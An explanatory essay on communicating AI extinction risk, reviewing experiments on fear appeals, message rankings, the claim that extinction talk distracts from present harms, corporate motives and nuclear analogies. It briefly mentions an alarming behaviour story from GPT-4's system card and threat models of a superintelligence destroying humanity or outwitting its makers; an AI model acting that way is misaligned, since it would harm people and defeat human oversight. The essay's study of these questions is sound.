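A warning about AI can change people's beliefs without changing which laws they support, and it can change both without leading anyone to act. Researchers have tested messages for all three effects, and their results seem to conflict. When people compare messages on different themes, they rank extinction last as a reason to act. But in an experiment that used only articles about catastrophic risk, the most frightening article produced the largest increases in perceived risk and in support for a pause in AI development.

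### How a message experiment works

Experiments can test whether an article about extinction changes minds. Researchers decide at random who reads the article and who reads nothing, or something unrelated (the control group), then ask both groups the same questions. With enough participants, the groups will be much alike in age, politics and earlier worry, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the article is the likely cause. Asking only the article's readers how worried they are wouldn't show its effect, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read it.

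Some researchers use weaker designs. They may question the same people before and after reading a message, with no control group. Participants may then change their answers because they have had time to think or have guessed what the researchers hope to find. Other researchers ask people which of several messages would move them most. This ranks the messages but doesn't show whether any of them has an effect.

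The choice of what to measure also matters. Someone who reads an article may come to think that extinction is a serious possibility and still oppose a new government agency, doubting that it would achieve anything. Someone else may tell a pollster that they support the agency but never write to their representative about it. Stated intentions are easier to measure than actions, but people often overestimate what they will do. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) therefore included signatures on real Change.org petitions among the outcomes in their experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

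Experiments are rare in this field. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI and found that about one in eight used a survey experiment. Hardly any of the empirical studies dealt with artificial general intelligence, the kind of system that extinction warnings are about.

### Fearful and hopeful articles

Johanna, then a master's student at the University of Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe, through misuse or because people lost control of it. One covered only the dangers, another described promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

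Participants then rated the existential risk from AI on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fearful article raised the ratings most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Two percent of the control group chose the top rating, compared with 9 percent of those who read the fearful article. Readers found the fearful article less credible, which seems to have limited its effect.

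The results for regulation were different. Johanna asked whether people would support a federal agency that regulated AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. Readers who felt more fear were more supportive, as were those who believed more strongly that regulation would work. The hopeful article frightened people less but seems to have made up for this by persuading them that regulation could succeed.

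The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause the most, and readers who felt hopeful were less likely to want one. This makes sense, since someone who thinks researchers are dealing with the problem has less reason to stop them. Readers of the fearful and hopeful articles were also slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or talk to someone about the risks.

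Johanna used only one article for each emotional tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results, as a reader of her summary pointed out. Her findings about fear and about belief in regulation are correlations within the experiment, because she randomly assigned the articles but couldn't assign feelings. She also wrote that she had tested too many things without robust hypotheses. If there are no real effects, 20 independent comparisons with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in each have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one. The effect of the fearful article on perceived risk is the most dependable result, because it appeared in all her measures of existential risk.

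### Why a threat may need a workable response

Psychologists were studying fear appeals, messages that describe a threat in order to change belief or behaviour, long before anyone tested such messages about AI. In 1965 Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students a booklet that urged them to get a tetanus injection. Students who read a gruesome version were more convinced that the injection was important than those who read a mild one. But whichever version they read, only about 3 percent got the injection, compared with about 28 percent of students who were also given a campus map with the health centre marked and encouraged to plan a time to go.

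Kim Witte proposed an influential explanation for results like this in 1992. In her model, people who hear about a threat first judge how serious it is and how likely it is to affect them. If it frightens them, they consider whether any response would work and whether they could carry it out. Those who think they can respond effectively try to reduce the danger, while the rest try to reduce their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is manipulative.

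Researchers disagree about how well threatening messages work when they don't tell people how to respond. Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok (2013) combined the few experiments that varied both the threat and people's belief that they could respond to it, and then measured behaviour. A stronger threat changed behaviour only when people thought they could do something about it. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 127 papers, a much larger and more varied set, with more than 27,000 participants. They found that fear appeals worked on average even without a recommended response. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile. It was 0.43 when the message also told people that they could act effectively, and 0.21 when it didn't.

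Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. This counts against Trippenbach and colleagues' suggestion that most people are likely to actively dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". A frightening message that offers no workable response is more likely to have a weak effect than a harmful one.

But most fear appeals in this research concerned health, where people can usually do something to protect themselves. A smoker can quit, and a student can walk to a clinic, but nobody can prevent superintelligence alone. A warning about AI has to convince people that governments or companies could reduce the danger and that ordinary people could influence them. Johanna's results on regulation suggest that articles can do the first, but the second is probably harder.

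### Which themes people say would move them

Trippenbach and colleagues tested whether extinction was the best subject to raise. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Participants saw four messages at a time, 15 times each, and picked the most and least compelling while thinking about actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

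Jobs came first and children second. Existential risk got the lowest score overall. According to the abstract, it was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method makes people choose between messages, so they can't call every one important. But it can't show how many people would act, because someone who would sign a petition for any of the 18 messages could make the same choices as someone who would never sign one. The study also had no control group, and participants didn't have to take any action afterward. Focus groups also gave reason for caution about the winning theme. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

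Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One message, in which the speaker described AI as "a good therapist" that had made them doubt reality, sharply lowered the mental health theme's score. Without it, people would have picked the theme as best about as often as worst. Other messages about extinction might also have scored higher or lower than the three tested.

The Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 people and 11 arguments about AI's harms. Rogers, Levin and Eubanks (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, report that the environmental argument increased people's willingness to act the most and extinction the least. On the lab's index, which compares the arguments with each other and does not give the percentage of people who would act, the environment scored 100, jobs 58 and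 extinction 14. Anger was more strongly linked to action than fear was, but the lab assigned arguments, not emotions, and people already inclined to protest may also be quicker to get angry.

Jobs was the top theme in one study but a middling one in the other. This may be because one study was American and the other British, or because their methods differed. Trippenbach and colleagues also didn't include an environmental theme, so they couldn't have found that it worked best. The low score for extinction is more convincing because both studies found it.

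The researchers behind both studies have an interest in the results. Trippenbach and his co-authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and they say openly that they want to mobilise the public. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Social Change Lab promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use and listed the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders. That fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI, and its executive director, Philip Eubanks, co-wrote the article that announced the environmental result. Random assignment protects against some kinds of bias, but not against a badly written argument for one theme. Replication by researchers who are not campaigning would help.

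Messages about extinction may do badly partly because extinction is hard to picture. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about a danger such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some stories followed one victim, while others used statistics to show the size of the problem. All of them raised concern, but those about a single victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

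The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only one set in an imagined future, which suggests that people can worry about a danger that hasn't happened yet. Weapons of mass destruction also did better than existential risk in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues. People can evidently respond to a large-scale danger when they can imagine a particular person suffering from a particular weapon. A story about extinction can also include a particular victim, but the writer would have to explain how the AI system came to kill her, and a specific explanation is easier to dispute than a general warning.

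### How far one sitting can change views

In an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025, researchers randomly assigned people to read mock news articles about either the benefits of AI or the risks of developing it further. The article they read strongly influenced what they believed about AI and whether they supported its development.

In the main part of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans texts about language models or recommendation systems. Half got a version that described the systems in human terms, such as how they "think", and half got a version that avoided such language. The wording made little or no difference to almost anything the researchers measured, including whom people blamed when AI caused harm.

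To check that reading could change views at all, the researchers gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms. Afterward, these readers thought AI was worse for society and were less confident in safety testing. The researchers estimated that the answers about society were roughly 147,000 times more probable if average views had shifted than if they hadn't.

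The result on loss of control, however, was inconclusive. The packet may have made people gloomier about AI in general without convincing them that machines could escape human control. The researchers also compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. They asked different questions about loss of control and safety testing before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order, so some of the drop in confidence in testing could come from the change of questions. The shift on society is more reliable because that question stayed the same.

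The Harvard event in March 2026, inspired by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had no control group either. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments. The audience also asked questions. About 180 people came. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 attendees who completed a survey both before and after the event.

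The average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 percent, but it could only move in jumps because people chose from broad ranges such as 40–60 and 60–80 percent. Fifty-four of the 89 people didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Those who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most, as these figures show. The figures leave out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

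| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern is believable because newcomers have less settled opinions. But 60 percent of 15 people is only nine, and the fall among experts comes from two people. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who had just changed their minds might have concluded that they hadn't known much before.

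Before Soares spoke, 93 percent of these people agreed with the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a poll that year. People who come to hear a speaker may be unusually willing to be persuaded, so the results don't show how a typical voter would react.

Without a control group, we also can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice in a room full of worried people. Some may have felt they should give a higher number, even anonymously. A fairer test would offer seats by lottery and ask the same question that evening of people who wanted a seat but didn't get one. It would also ask everyone again a month later, since nobody knows how long the change lasted. Soares was the speaker, a co-author of the study and the president of an institute that campaigns against building superintelligence,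 so he had an interest in the result.

### Whether to lead with everyday harms

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with jobs, children and relationships. They argue that once enough people press for action on these, politicians will adopt measures such as safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which can later also help against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a lasting environmental agenda. They admit this might not happen. A campaign about chatbots and suicide could end with age limits or parental controls, which would do nothing about superintelligence.

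The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) gives similar advice for a different reason. It recommends using real examples of harm to communities, especially marginalised ones, so that people see AI as a question of social justice. It also recommends stressing humans' role in designing and running AI systems. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that changing the wording alone won't achieve much of this, at least in one sitting, though giving examples of actual harm is a much bigger change than using a different verb.

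Critics find it evasive for people whose real fear is extinction to talk about something else. Soares argued in a 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, that people should say plainly what they believe. He wrote that listeners pick up on embarrassment, so speakers who treat the danger as shameful to mention teach others to do the same. Voters may also feel tricked if they learn that a campaign about children's chatbots was meant to build support for controls on superintelligence, and opponents will be quick to tell them. This criticism doesn't apply to people who think present harms are more urgent, since they are saying what they mean.

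A reader of the study by Ward and colleagues raised the related objection that making people more concerned is worthwhile only if they also come to understand something true about the danger. A story can be vivid but misleading, and the researchers themselves suggest that the television series *Chernobyl* may have gone too far in the case of nuclear power.

The response to Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 complicates the advice further, because it shows that a warning of extinction can attract enormous attention. The message experiments could not have predicted this, since their participants had agreed to read whatever the researchers showed them. But the response doesn't show that the warning made people act. Readers may have worried briefly and done nothing, as the rankings of themes would suggest.

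Coxon's warning also came from an insider. Johanna's results suggest that frightening articles lose some of their effect because readers doubt them. If so, insiders may be able to restore it. The audience matters too. ControlAI, a campaign group that speaks openly about extinction, has won the public support of more than a hundred British parliamentarians, who can do far more about the danger than most survey respondents.

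The evidence supports leading with everyday harms to get large numbers of people to act on AI. It gives much less reason to avoid mentioning extinction, since frank warnings do raise perceived risk and support for a pause. None of these experiments tested a frank warning from an insider together with a specific bill that readers could ask their representative to support. After September 2026, campaigners could easily send such a message, and sending it to a random half of a mailing list would be enough for a first test.

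## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

In June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." It became a standard reference for the distraction hypothesis. As Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues summarise it in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the editors complained that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race each other in developing AI, a race that brings AI companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The editors also complained that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate a discussion that should include many other people.

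Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made the charge more forcefully in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list harms that AI products already cause, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in health care and management software that cheats workers out of wages. They argue that company laboratories publish bad research exaggerating what their systems can do, that people who fear extinction cite it, and that regulators then turn to "imaginary scenarios". Their example is the summer of 2023, when AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments that Hanna and Bender call toothless.

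They compare language models to Magic 8 Balls, a fortune-telling toy, and deny that the models can reason at all. That denial is hard to reconcile with later results, such as OpenAI's on the Navier–Stokes equations, but the harms they list don't depend on it.

Other critics suggest why attention to one danger might reduce attention to another. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and three co-authors argue that people and institutions have limited attention and follow each other's cues about where to direct it. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) describes a contrast effect, in which concerns about privacy or misinformation seem trivial compared with human extinction. In *Nature and the Machines*, a reply to the editorial, Price and Connelly (2023) call it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. They are right about individuals,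 but a committee with time for only six hearings has to leave some issues out.

The hypothesis that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms combines four separate claims, about readers' concern, newspaper space, research money and legislators' time. For example, readers could still care about biased hiring software while the one committee that could act on it spent its year on superintelligence.

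### Readers' concern

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about readers in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered all three, putting their hypotheses and methods on record beforehand. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

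Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone. Everyone then rated statements about what AI might do. In Study 1 they rated AI's *capability*, meaning how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix up two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately about *likelihood* (whether the problem would happen within ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it did). Study 3 included all three ratings.

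The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.01 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
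| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and the adjusted p-values account for the false positives that so many tests can produce.

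The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe and, if anything, more capable of causing immediate harm too. The only sign of distraction came in Study 2, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the result was worth following up. The effect disappeared in the larger Study 3, whose published figures imply that the true effect was roughly between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. But Study 3 included no Britons, so it can't exclude an effect that exists only in Britain.

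In Study 3, people in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange, because a catastrophe for all humanity would surely be worse than biased software. Perhaps people rated anything serious highly. If so, the impact scale could not have detected much of the contrast effect that BMJ describes.

The experiments are also limited because participants read five headlines in one sitting, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage. More importantly, the questionnaire itself reminded people of immediate harms. Someone who has read only about extinction for a month may still tell a researcher that biased algorithms are a serious problem, but may never think of them unless asked. The experiments could not have detected that, since they measured what people believe much better than what comes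 to mind unprompted.

The paper's title states that existential risk narratives "do not distract", which is stronger than the wording inside, where Hoes and Gilardi report no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Still, the simple claim that reading about extinction makes other harms look trivial to readers is probably false, because if it were true, these headlines should have produced some consistent sign of it across the studies.

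### Newspaper space and research money

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as humanlike, draws a similar conclusion about individuals but points out that the experiments don't settle whether talk of extinction draws funding, expertise and regulation away from present harms. There is much less evidence on that question.

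Counts from 27 countries suggest that existential risk takes up too little of ordinary news coverage to crowd out much else. The first weeks of September 2026 were different. The technology writer Karl Bode complained that the words "fascism", "corruption" and "deregulation" were conspicuously absent from coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation (Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*). He thinks the press overlooked a deadlier problem, that American regulators no longer work. He may be right that reporters neglected it, but they had neglected it before September too. To show displacement, somebody would have to count stories about deepfakes, bias and failed regulators before and during those weeks, since the extinction coverage may have replaced stories on unrelated subjects such as football.

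The coverage also gave critics a reason to write about present harms. On 24 September, Jacobin published its article on AI in war and health care, explicitly in response to talk of a future catastrophe. One article is weak evidence, but it illustrates how attention to one danger of a technology can spread to others.

Funding for work on present harms did not suddenly collapse after the open letters of spring 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Hanna's institute received $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These figures don't show what the groups would have received if nobody had mentioned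 extinction, and foundations often take many months to change what they fund.

Much of the money for work on existential risk comes from donors such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who might not have funded research on biased hiring software anyway. Work on existential risk is more likely to compete with work on present harms for researchers than for money. If warnings of extinction lead enough gifted doctoral students to study superintelligence instead of wrongful arrests, research on present harms loses expertise even if its grants grow.

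### Legislators' time

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. One hearing was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, so the senators gave some time to present harms. Leach thinks the hearings still obscured such harms, but she attributes this to three beliefs that have little to do with extinction: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies advance the national interest by building it.

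Sam Altman spoke of tools that might one day help cure cancer, but admitted current systems couldn't. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the Senate subcommittee, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. Even Stuart Russell, who has warned for years about loss of control, told the senators that success would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Blumenthal believed superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but still said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

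If Leach is right, hope distracted the senators more than fear did. But she set out to find beliefs that favour the industry and did not measure how long anyone spent on each subject. Her analysis therefore can't rule out that talk of extinction took up time the senators would otherwise have given to discrimination.

The laws and orders that followed don't fit the hypothesis well. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, although it came late in the year that extinction became a public issue. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. In both cases, politicians acted on present harms, either alongside existential risk or instead of it.

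The AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023 gives some support to the claim that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international processes were already dealing with bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find this focus unsurprising at an international meeting, just as a climate summit gives more time to global warming than to local air pollution. That is a reasonable defence, but ministers had little time at the summit, and most of the discussion of risk went to one side of the debate.

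In the other case, from Europe, Kayser-Bril (2026) notes in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement in September 2023 and within seconds praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. He writes that she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. This is the most direct example of what the *Nature* editors feared. But the order of events doesn't show that talk of extinction weakened the law, because lobbying and the fear of falling behind America could have done so by themselves.

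Arvind Narayanan, who thinks governments should ignore p(doom) figures, once accepted the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared, he said publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He no longer believed the claim about policy either, because since Biden's order he had seen people concerned with safety and those concerned with ethics benefit from each other's work, even though they were reluctant to cooperate.

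Nobody has yet shown that warnings of extinction drew much legislative attention away from present harms overall, though they probably did at particular meetings. Swoboda and colleagues go a little further and call the hypothesis largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in that conclusion, and their evidence on laws ends in 2024.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

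Many critics add that AI companies gain from talk of extinction because it advertises how powerful their products are, leads to rules that only large firms can afford to follow, or moves blame from what the products do now to what they might do later.

Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) extends the advertising charge from speeches to system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's training and failures. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included an alarming story about the model's behaviour but left out the testers' prompts and interventions. Writers such as Yuval Noah Harari then repeated the story to a large audience. The article suggests that companies volunteer such stories because no paid advertisement could impress people as much. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the practice "doom trolling" (Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*). He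 wants the laboratories to behave like ordinary makers of consumer products, who explain what their tools are good for and say they don't intend to endanger anyone.

Kayser-Bril compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives have found a new method, talking about enormous future dangers so that discrimination and deepfakes look small. He thinks they probably noticed that the story worked and kept telling it, rather than planning it at a secret meeting.

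His comparison also gives the best reason for doubt, since he observes that even the nuclear industry, which knows about catastrophic risk, has always played down its dangers. If frightening the public were good for business, some other industry would probably have discovered this by now. Swoboda and colleagues think that frightening the public would be a risky strategy, because alarmed voters and politicians are likely to demand more regulation of today's products.

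The charge about rules dates from 2023, when Altman called for government licences. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* quotes Emad Mostaque, then head of the smaller company Stability AI, as saying that licences "are a kinda moat", meaning they protect established firms from competitors. That is a fair objection to licensing. Altman did tell the Senate that a new law should not stop small companies and open-source developers, but Leach regards this as rhetoric that serves large firms.

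Companies' positions on actual bills are better evidence of what they want than their statements at hearings. OpenAI and Meta opposed the California bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed. The bill applied only to the largest models, so it would have burdened both companies and spared most of their smaller rivals. Their opposition is consistent with self-interest, but it shows that warnings of extinction can also lead to bills that the companies oppose, so they can't count on the warnings to bring them the laws they want.

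The evidence that companies talk about future AI risks to escape blame for present harms is mixed. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, without shifting the discussion to superintelligence. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to a financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks. A company that wanted to spread as much fear as possible would have little reason to silence its staff, though it might want to control which fears they spread.

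Ball made a subtler version of the charge in October 2026. He argues that the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that politicians and journalists have few means of questioning it. Extinction fits the myth well, since only a genius could build something so dangerous. Ball adds that the industry's leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves." This makes his argument stronger than an accusation of lying, because it is compatible with evidence of sincerity such as Coxon's lost shares and the frightened posts of his colleagues. But his argument can't establish whether the danger is real, because people could believe a true warning because it flatters them.

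Some accusations against AI companies cannot be tested. In June 2026 Anthropic said that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause the development of frontier AI. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute treated this as one more attempt to manufacture public trust. If critics read a warning as marketing, a call for a pause as a way to win trust, and silence as a cover-up, then nothing a company does could count against their view. Axios describes the same problem from the companies' side, since whatever they say about the future of AI sounds suspicious. Amodei complained about this in August 2026, in remarks that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison (2026)). He thought the most accurate criticism of companies like his was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised, and he wished people would say that "instead of all this stuff about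 messaging and marketing."

### Motive and truth

Suppose a woman who sells flood insurance tells a village that the river will burst its banks. She profits if people believe her, so they shouldn't simply take her word for it. But her commission doesn't affect whether the river will flood. The villagers can check the water level themselves or ask a hydrologist who doesn't sell insurance.

A company's interests give people a reason to discount its unsupported claims about AI, especially p(doom) figures, which rest almost entirely on judgement. They don't give people a reason to dismiss an argument that outsiders can check. Many of the people who give the warning also have nothing to sell. Yoshua Bengio is an academic, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely, and many other professors signed the statement on extinction. Marketing doesn't explain why they spoke, though some of them may be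 wrong, or may have absorbed the industry's picture of itself, as Ball would say.

The distraction hypothesis can also serve a company's interests. In late 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out more immediate challenges. Meta is one of the largest AI companies and opposes a coordinated slowdown. That is no reason to reject the hypothesis, which Hanna and Bender held without any such interest.

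A few critics treat these questions separately. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made the real dangers of AI worse. Yet in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he also defends Coxon against false stories about his career and unsupported claims that he was a Democratic operative. Marcus writes that Coxon could testify to what his colleagues believed, but that the prediction itself was speculation beyond his expertise. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* uses the warnings against the companies and asks why ruthless private firms should have such power over the future. Readers who accept that argument will be less inclined to trust the industry, which makes it harder to see the warnings as advertising.

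### Joining the two concerns

Some researchers think the debate rests on a false division between present harms and extinction risk. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field of AI safety should not sharply separate catastrophic harms from other harms. In their Time article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan suggest that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

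The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh develops this idea most fully in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Most accounts describe what she calls a decisive risk, an abrupt event in which a superintelligence destroys humanity or permanently cripples it. She contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions, each survivable, weaken society over the years until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. The disruptions are present harms such as manipulation, surveillance and lost jobs.

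Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals have turned household devices into networks for attacking power grids. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of information riot. Governments busy with their own crises can't work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Each failure makes the next one more likely and harder to repair, without any AI seeking power or outwitting its makers.

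Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This explains how a collapse could become global, but a global collapse need not be permanent. The survivors of her blackout would still have books and farmland, and some would know how to repair a power station. To count as existential, the damage would have to prevent recovery permanently, and her scenario shows only that this is conceivable. She also accepts that accumulative risk is hard to predict, and says researchers should simulate how the harms interact and look for early signs that a threshold is near.

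If she is right, a regulator who limits surveillance or fake news also reduces existential risk, so there is less reason to treat present harms and extinction as competing for attention. She proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators monitor risks to the whole banking system. She also proposes central, international oversight of the most advanced AI, because a sudden takeover would leave no time for harms to accumulate.

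Reducing present harms and preventing extinction don't always require the same work. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which could reduce discrimination but might do nothing to stop a superintelligence from pursuing the wrong goals. An engineer with one free month would have to choose which problem to work on.

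## The comparison with nuclear weapons

People compare AI with nuclear weapons for several purposes, and the policy they recommend depends on the purpose. The 2023 statement on extinction used the comparison only to convey severity and proposed no policy. Some people use it to describe a race between the United States and China, which usually leads them to recommend developing AI faster. Others want to copy an institution that governs nuclear technology, such as an international inspectorate. Some strategists want rival states to deter each other from building superintelligence, much as nuclear powers deter each other from attacking.

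A good objection to one use of the comparison may not apply to another. Anyone can copy an AI model, unlike a warhead, which matters a great deal to someone designing inspections. This difference doesn't affect the 2023 statement, which also mentions pandemics and clearly doesn't imply that all three dangers work the same way. To refute the statement, a critic would have to show that AI couldn't do comparable harm or was very unlikely to. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) quotes Elon Musk's stronger claim that AI is a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons, which he could defend only by estimating both risks.

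People who want a nuclear-style institution also disagree about which one. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and UN Secretary-General António Guterres have all pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites worldwide. Altman has also suggested a counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American power plants. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, named after the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. A licensing agency would make laboratories wait until they had shown that their systems were safe, whereas a Manhattan Project would aim to speed up their work.

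### A licence to build a reactor

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the statement on extinction, a US Senate subcommittee questioned Altman about regulation. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator Lindsey Graham said that the atom bomb had "put a cloud over humanity" but that nuclear power might help against climate change. He pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a commission, and asked whether AI tools should need licences too. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman replied. He also agreed that the licensing agency should be able to take a company's licence away, even if that put the company out of business.

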